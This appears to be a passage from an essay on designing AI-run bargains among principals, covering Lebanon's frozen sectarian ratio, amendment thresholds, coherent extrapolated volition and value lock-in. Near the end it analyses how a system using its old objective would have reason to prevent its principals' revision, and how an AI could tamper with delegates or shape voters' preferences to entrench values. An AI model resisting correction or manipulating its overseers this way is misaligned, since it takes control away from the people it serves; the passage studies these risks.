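Lebanon is the best-known national example of frozen weights. At independence in 1943, Christian and Muslim leaders made an unwritten agreement called the National Pact. By convention, the president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Parliament had six Christian members for every five Muslims, counting the Druze as Muslims, which meant 30 seats to 25 in the first parliament.

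The ratio rested on a 1932 census, taken under French rule, which recorded a narrow Christian majority. That count was contested because the result depended on how officials treated emigrants, many of them Christian, and residents without recognized citizenship. Lebanon has not held another official census. A new one would have given some communities grounds to demand a larger share, so those who expected to lose had good reason to prevent it. Parties to other bargains can likewise protect their shares by blocking the measurement that sets them.

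The ratio survived a short conflict in 1958, but civil war broke out in 1975 and lasted until 1990. The Taif Agreement of 1989 replaced the ratio with another fixed one, dividing the seats equally between Christians and Muslims, and moved much of the president's authority to the cabinet. By then, most estimates put Christians well below half of the population. The agreement also made abolishing sectarian quotas a national goal but set no deadline, and the quotas remain.

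Historians disagree about how far the frozen shares caused the war. Some stress the growing Muslim majority and its demands for more power. Others give more weight to the armed Palestinian groups that moved their base to Lebanon after Jordan expelled them around 1970, to Syrian and Israeli intervention, or to the poverty of regions that had not shared in the economic boom. The change in seats was also small for such a long war, since the Christian share fell only from about 55 per cent to 50. Still, the case shows that a fixed ratio can stay in force for decades after the population figures behind it are out of date, and that a country may then revise it only after a catastrophe.

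### People who had no delegate

Someone born after the first bargain starts the new round with no existing share and no power. Suppose Ann and the changed Ben have settled on 2 each when Cara joins. She too values domain 1 at 3 and domain 2 at 1. If the existing deal is the fallback, Ann and Ben already hold everything, so Cara gets 0 whatever weight her utility gets. A fallback based on power would probably leave her no better off. With a fallback of 0 for all three and equal weights, each gets about 1.33. If Ann and Ben instead keep half of their existing shares as a fallback, they get about 1.67 each and Cara gets about 0.67.

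So giving newcomers an equal weight isn't enough if the old terms leave nothing to bargain over. The agreement also has to set something aside for them or let part of everyone's share lapse at each round. In a stable population this need not take much from existing members, because the shares freed by deaths are about enough for the people being born. But this works only if shares return to the common pool when their holders die. If people can leave their shares to heirs, Cara's position depends on who her parents were.

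The loss from admitting Cara may fall very unevenly on the others. Suppose Ben's preferences had never changed and Cara shared his preference for domain 2. A three-way bargain with equal weights and a fallback of 0 would leave Ann with all of domain 1, still worth 3 to her, while Ben and Cara would split domain 2 and get 1.5 each. The whole loss would therefore fall on Ben, even though Cara agrees with him. A delegate that pursues only its own principal's share would have reason to oppose newcomers with similar tastes, and might welcome those who want things its principal doesn't value.

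People whom the designers left out of the first round have a stronger claim than people who didn't yet exist. If Cara was alive then and the designers missed her, she could have had 1.5 from the start had they included her. They could estimate what she is owed by rerunning the original bargain with her delegate included. That result would be a fairer fallback for her than 0, which would let the others benefit from her exclusion.

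Newcomers also inherit promises that other people made. Ben's claim to year 2 should survive Cara's arrival, because he has already given something up in exchange for it. Without some limit, though, Ann and Ben could promise each other everything for the next century and leave Cara with only their obligations. A cap on how much of the future the existing principals may promise away would protect her, but they have little reason to adopt one, and no delegate represents her when they decide.

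## Writing the rule for changing the agreement

A cap on what Ann and Ben may promise each other protects Cara only if they can't repeal it. The review date, the fallback and the weights are equally open to change. The agreement therefore needs a rule that settles who may propose a change, how many principals must support it, which terms no vote may change, and whether the rule can be used to change itself.

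### What the principals vote on

Letting a majority set the terms directly would be dangerous. If 100 principals share 100 units equally, 51 of them could vote to take everything, raising their shares from 1 unit to about 1.96 and leaving the other 49 with nothing. Letting a majority reopen the bargain is safer, because the delegates would then negotiate from the agreed fallback with the agreed weights. But a majority that could change the fallback or the weights could do the same damage indirectly, so these need to be harder to change than the terms.

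Someone also has to put proposals on the agenda. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) design a revision process for the written principles that developers use to train a language model, with Denmark as their example. Any participant may propose that a provision count as contested. The proposer has to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, that it is shared by a constituency rather than held by scattered individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts. The document then includes a minority wording beside the main one, and a later review can make it the main wording. If one group's wording stays in the minority over many versions, that is some evidence that others have captured the process.

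Beltoft and colleagues also report a simulation in which the process withstood bad faith from half of the citizens. But they assumed that three-quarters of the people on the deliberating body meant well, and a real process would somehow have to ensure that.

Delegates could make the proposals themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes AI agents that can add, modify or repeal the rules they act under. Each agent may propose up to two amendments a round, and the agents vote immediately, without debate. If each of eight billion people had a delegate, the same limit would allow 16 billion proposals a round, so a simulated bargain would need a further requirement for proposals, such as support from one principal in a hundred.

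### What each threshold does

Suppose all 100 principals supported the first deal, and each year 5 more come to favour a particular change. The change has 55 votes in year 11, 70 in year 14 and all 100 in year 20. The table shows person-years, meaning the number of people living under terms they don't want, added up over the years.

| Votes needed | Change passes | People who still prefer the old terms | Person-years spent waiting for the change | Person-years under unwanted new terms | Total |
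|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Year 11 | 45 | 275 | 225 | 500 |
| 67 | Year 14 | 30 | 455 | 105 | 560 |
| 100 | Year 20 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 950 |

A simple majority has the lowest total because it sides with the larger group every year. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives a short general proof that majority rule maximizes the sum of voters' expected satisfaction if everyone cares equally about getting their way.

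People who rely on the old terms may have more at stake, for instance because they trained for work that the new terms would end. If each of them would lose *r* times as much as each supporter of the change would gain, requiring supporters to outnumber them by at least *r* to 1 minimizes the total harm. A two-thirds rule is about right if *r* is 2, and a three-quarters rule if *r* is 3. By this reasoning, requiring unanimity among 100 people makes sense only if one person's loss would outweigh the gains of the other 99.

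A high threshold is a crude way to protect reliance, because it also protects people who merely prefer the old terms and have given up nothing for them. The agreement could instead let the change pass in year 11 and keep any debts to the 45 in force. It could also require notice, so that a change passed in year 11 takes effect in year 14. That is the same start date as under the two-thirds rule, but the people the change hurts would have three years to prepare. A second vote just before the change takes effect would stop it if its majority had not lasted. Sweden has a similar rule for constitutional amendments, which parliament must pass twice in the same form with a general election in between.

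### Rules that survive their own vote

Until 2000, school bonds in California needed approval from two-thirds of voters, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. In 2000, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote and lowered the requirement to 55 per cent. If a simple majority could also change the threshold in the example above, 55 principals could lower it in year 11 and then pass their change, three years before they had two-thirds.

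Barbera and Jackson use this case to introduce a general theory. In their model, a voting rule is the number of votes *s*, out of *n*, that a proposal needs to replace the status quo. Each voter has some probability of favouring change on any future question, and prefers the rule that most often gives them the outcome they want. A rule *s* is self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than *s* voters prefer the alternative. A constitution is a pair (*s*, *S*), in which *s* applies to ordinary decisions and *S* to changing *s*. It is self-stable if, for every alternative to *s*, fewer than *S* voters prefer the alternative.

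If all voters are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is self-stable, and with an odd number of voters it is the only self-stable rule. If they differ, there may be no self-stable rule. In one of the paper's examples, three voters each have a 1/2 probability of favouring change, a fourth has 3/8 and a fifth has 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of 2 votes, the fourth prefers 3 and the fifth prefers 4. When the threshold is 3, the first three have enough votes to lower it to 2, but then the other two have enough votes to raise it back to 3. No other threshold is self-stable either.

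A separate rule for changing the voting rule solves this. Barbera and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing that rule, is self-stable in every society their model covers, because at least one voter always objects to any change in the ordinary threshold, whether up or down.

The more familiar combination of simple majority and two-thirds can fail. Suppose 5 of 16 voters almost never favour change and the other 11 almost always do. The 11 would prefer a threshold of 6 votes, because whenever 6 people support a change, each of the 11 is more likely than not to be one of them. Two-thirds of 16 rounds up to 11, so they have just enough votes to lower the threshold to 6.

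A safeguard that enough people would vote to remove fails when a large group wants what it forbids, which is the only time anyone needs it. By then, Ben may already have given up year 1 because he trusted the safeguard.

But a rule can last without being good, and Barbera and Jackson say they are explaining which constitutions survive, not which are better. For example, if billions of principals had to agree unanimously, one stubborn person or faulty delegate could block every reform of the voting rule. The model also assumes a fixed population, so it leaves out people like Cara, and it gives every voter an equal vote.

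### When voters can remove other voters

These results depend heavily on equal votes. Suppose five people decide by majority, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. Each then gets the outcome they want 68.75 per cent of the time. If three of them pass a rule that counts only their own votes, those three get the outcome they want 75 per cent of the time, and the other two 50 per cent. Three votes are enough to pass the rule, and the other two can no longer vote to undo it.

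Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studies proposals of this kind. Dictatorship is the only rule that no vote can replace when voters, like these, might vote either way on a proposal that makes no difference to them. The result assumes that voters don't think ahead. If they did, each of the three might refuse to exclude the other two for fear of being excluded next. Gafni also analyses voters who reason this way.

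Gafni is also sceptical about relying on a separate amendment rule, because people with ordinary powers over budgets, appointments and emergencies can make it ineffective. The best-known case is Germany in 1933, where the Weimar constitution required a two-thirds vote in parliament for any constitutional change. Hitler's government used emergency powers to arrest Communist deputies and some Social Democrats, and stormtroopers crowded the building during the vote. Parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, letting the cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution.

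In a simulated bargain, the comparable powers belong to whoever updates the delegates and counts their votes. In year 11 of the example, 45 principals oppose the change. If someone tampers with 20 of their delegates so that they vote for it, the change gets 75 votes and passes, even though the two-thirds rule is unchanged. The agreement has to protect the list of principals and the accuracy of their delegates at least as strongly as the threshold.

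### How coherent extrapolated volition revises itself

Coherent extrapolated volition is the main proposal for an AI objective that provides for its own replacement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) uses the term "initial dynamic" for the version that programmers write. This version predicts people's wishes, including what procedure they would want in its place. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the list of who counts, which a majority might extend to chimpanzees. It may also replace itself with a legislature or a constitution, or shut down.

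Yudkowsky changed his mind about the threshold while writing. At first he wanted the system to need broad agreement before steering humanity towards a particular future, but much less before preventing something. A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of people might then cancel a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent. Two days later he decided that such rules shouldn't apply to rewriting the procedure itself, because a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to abolish if abolishing it also requires compromise. Barbera and Jackson's always-stable constitution instead makes the voting rule the hardest thing to change. This protects people better against a bad majority, but Yudkowsky's approach makes mistakes in the first draft easier to correct.

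He also wanted the initial dynamic to avoid irreversible steps. For example, a system that gave each person separate control over their own future could never become collective, because nobody would have the authority to change how those futures interact. A collective system could still decide to become individual, so he starts with a collective one.

The programmers may stop the system but not steer it. They could appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer is no, they may try another starting procedure, but Yudkowsky would allow only about three attempts, because a team that looked at sixteen possible futures could pick the one it liked best. The system also has to stop safely if people's wishes are too chaotic to predict. Once it is running irrevocably, the programmers have no special role, and correction depends on the system's own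 forecasts: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

Those forecasts might not protect a minority. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, because he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He guesses that the successor will include a bill of rights, which may bind every later system even if people change their minds. An early forecast of what people want would then fix part of the future permanently.

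Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objects to computing a "final" volition in advance and giving it to an AI as its values. He argues that history has always been a process without an end, and prefers a continuing interaction between the AI and humanity. The objection is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, whose system is supposed to leave options open where people's decisions are unpredictable, and to move towards direct voting as people grow wiser. But until people can vote directly, those who disagree with the forecast of their wishes can't outvote it. A simulated bargain has the same weakness if only delegates vote on changes. This is a good reason to ask the principals themselves about the most important changes.

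A participant in *CEV-inspired models* described repeated self-revision as a sequence. CEV-0 contains many arbitrary choices. Its output defines CEV-1, including how to combine people's preferences, whether animals count, and what to do about people who alter their own preferences to gain influence. CEV-1 then produces CEV-2 in the same way.

The sequence might settle, cycle or diverge, and where it ends might depend on where it began. Barbera and Jackson's identical voters settle on simple majority, while their five mixed voters cycle between thresholds of 2 and 3. The sequence would diverge if, for example, each version doubled how far ahead it extrapolated people's wishes, from 50 years to 100 to 200. The participant suggested that each version should have to pass basic sanity checks, but conceded that these might only reflect the designers' biases. Settling doesn't prove success, since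 Gafni's voters can settle on a dictator.

Another participant replied that once a version becomes a utility function, it will generally stay that way. Ann and Ben's system shows why. By their original values, the first division scores 6 in total, while the new bargain after Ben's reversal, which gives him all of domain 2 and a third of domain 1, scores only 5.33. A system still using those values counts the revision as a loss and has a reason to prevent it. The principals' decision therefore has to replace the objective even if the revision scores lower under the old one. The "indifferent" agents described earlier are one attempt to build a system that would accept this.

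### Two routes to value lock-in

An overly rigid rule for changing the agreement is one route to lock-in, where early values govern permanently. *AGI and lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed specifications of values far into the future. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions among several developments that are fairly likely within current lifetimes and could have extremely lasting effects. Its author says in a summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, that he is not very confident they will occur. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents a scenario, rather than a forecast based on data, in which systems in 2050 still pursue the values of 2026 against people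 whose preferences have changed.

A low threshold doesn't rule out this kind of lock-in, because the system can influence the voters. In the model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, values set by a developer pull the whole population towards them and make its subcultures less distinct, even when people have little influence on one another. Suppose that 5 of the 100 principals come to favour a change each year, but living under the current system wins back a tenth of the change's supporters. Their number then climbs towards 50 but never passes it, so the change never gets even a simple majority. For the threshold to work, the designer also has to limit how far the system shapes people's preferences.

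A rule can also be so loose that one temporary majority can end all later revision. Suppose that 55 of 100 principals support a change in year 11, but only 40 still do by year 13. The other 60 could reverse a change to the terms, but not if the first vote had also abolished future votes. Even a 2 per cent chance in each round that a majority forms and ends revision adds up to about a 64 per cent chance over 50 rounds. If the principals must confirm the decision some years later, and only one such majority in ten lasts that long, the figure falls to about 10 per cent.

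Designers could check for rigidity by asking new people the original questions. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a language model, an exercise it called Collective Constitutional AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says that the model trained on the public's principles performed as well as or better than the company's standard one. It is unclear whether anyone has since repeated the exercise with a fresh sample. Small differences in a repeat could be due to chance, because two random samples of 1,000 from an unchanged public can easily differ by 4 percentage points on an evenly divided question. Drawing two samples at the same time and a third some years later would help separate real change from chance.

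### Entrenching only the power to revise

One way to avoid both dangers is to leave everything open to change except the power to make changes. Protecting a clause from ordinary amendment is called entrenchment. Here it would only stop a majority from cancelling future votes, so the designers wouldn't need to know which values are right.

The protected part soon has to cover more than the right to vote, though. That right does little for people if the majority can remove them from the list of principals, their delegates misrepresent them, or their proposals never reach the agenda, and it does nothing if the AI system can ignore the result. The clause would have to guard against all of these problems. It would also have to protect the fallback and the weights, since a majority could otherwise change them and leave everyone with a vote but no bargaining power. Each addition involves a judgement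 about values. For example, guaranteeing every principal an equal vote also means deciding who or what can be a principal.

Drafters of national constitutions have faced the same difficulty. Germany's Basic Law of 1949, written with the collapse of the Weimar Republic in mind, forbids amendments that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy. It also protects the division of the country into federal states, a much more local preference. But another article allows the German people to replace the whole document with a new constitution.

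The United States Constitution shows that drafters can entrench an injustice by the same means. Until 1808 it barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. It still bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. California, with about 39 million people, therefore has two senators, the same number as Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000. The text doesn't specify whether the clause protects itself, and lawyers have long argued over whether an amendment could repeal it first and then change the Senate. The terms of a simulated bargain should specify whether its protections can themselves be repealed, since otherwise a majority could repeal a protection and then make the change it had blocked.

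Allowing slow amendment seems better than banning it, especially if the AI system can enforce the agreement against everyone and nobody could overthrow it. The agreement could require three-quarters of the principals to approve any change to the protected clauses in two votes ten years apart, and apply the same requirement to changes in that rule. A temporary majority could then rarely end revision, while people who found a serious error in the protected clauses could still correct it. Because correction would take at least ten years, the agreement should protect few clauses.
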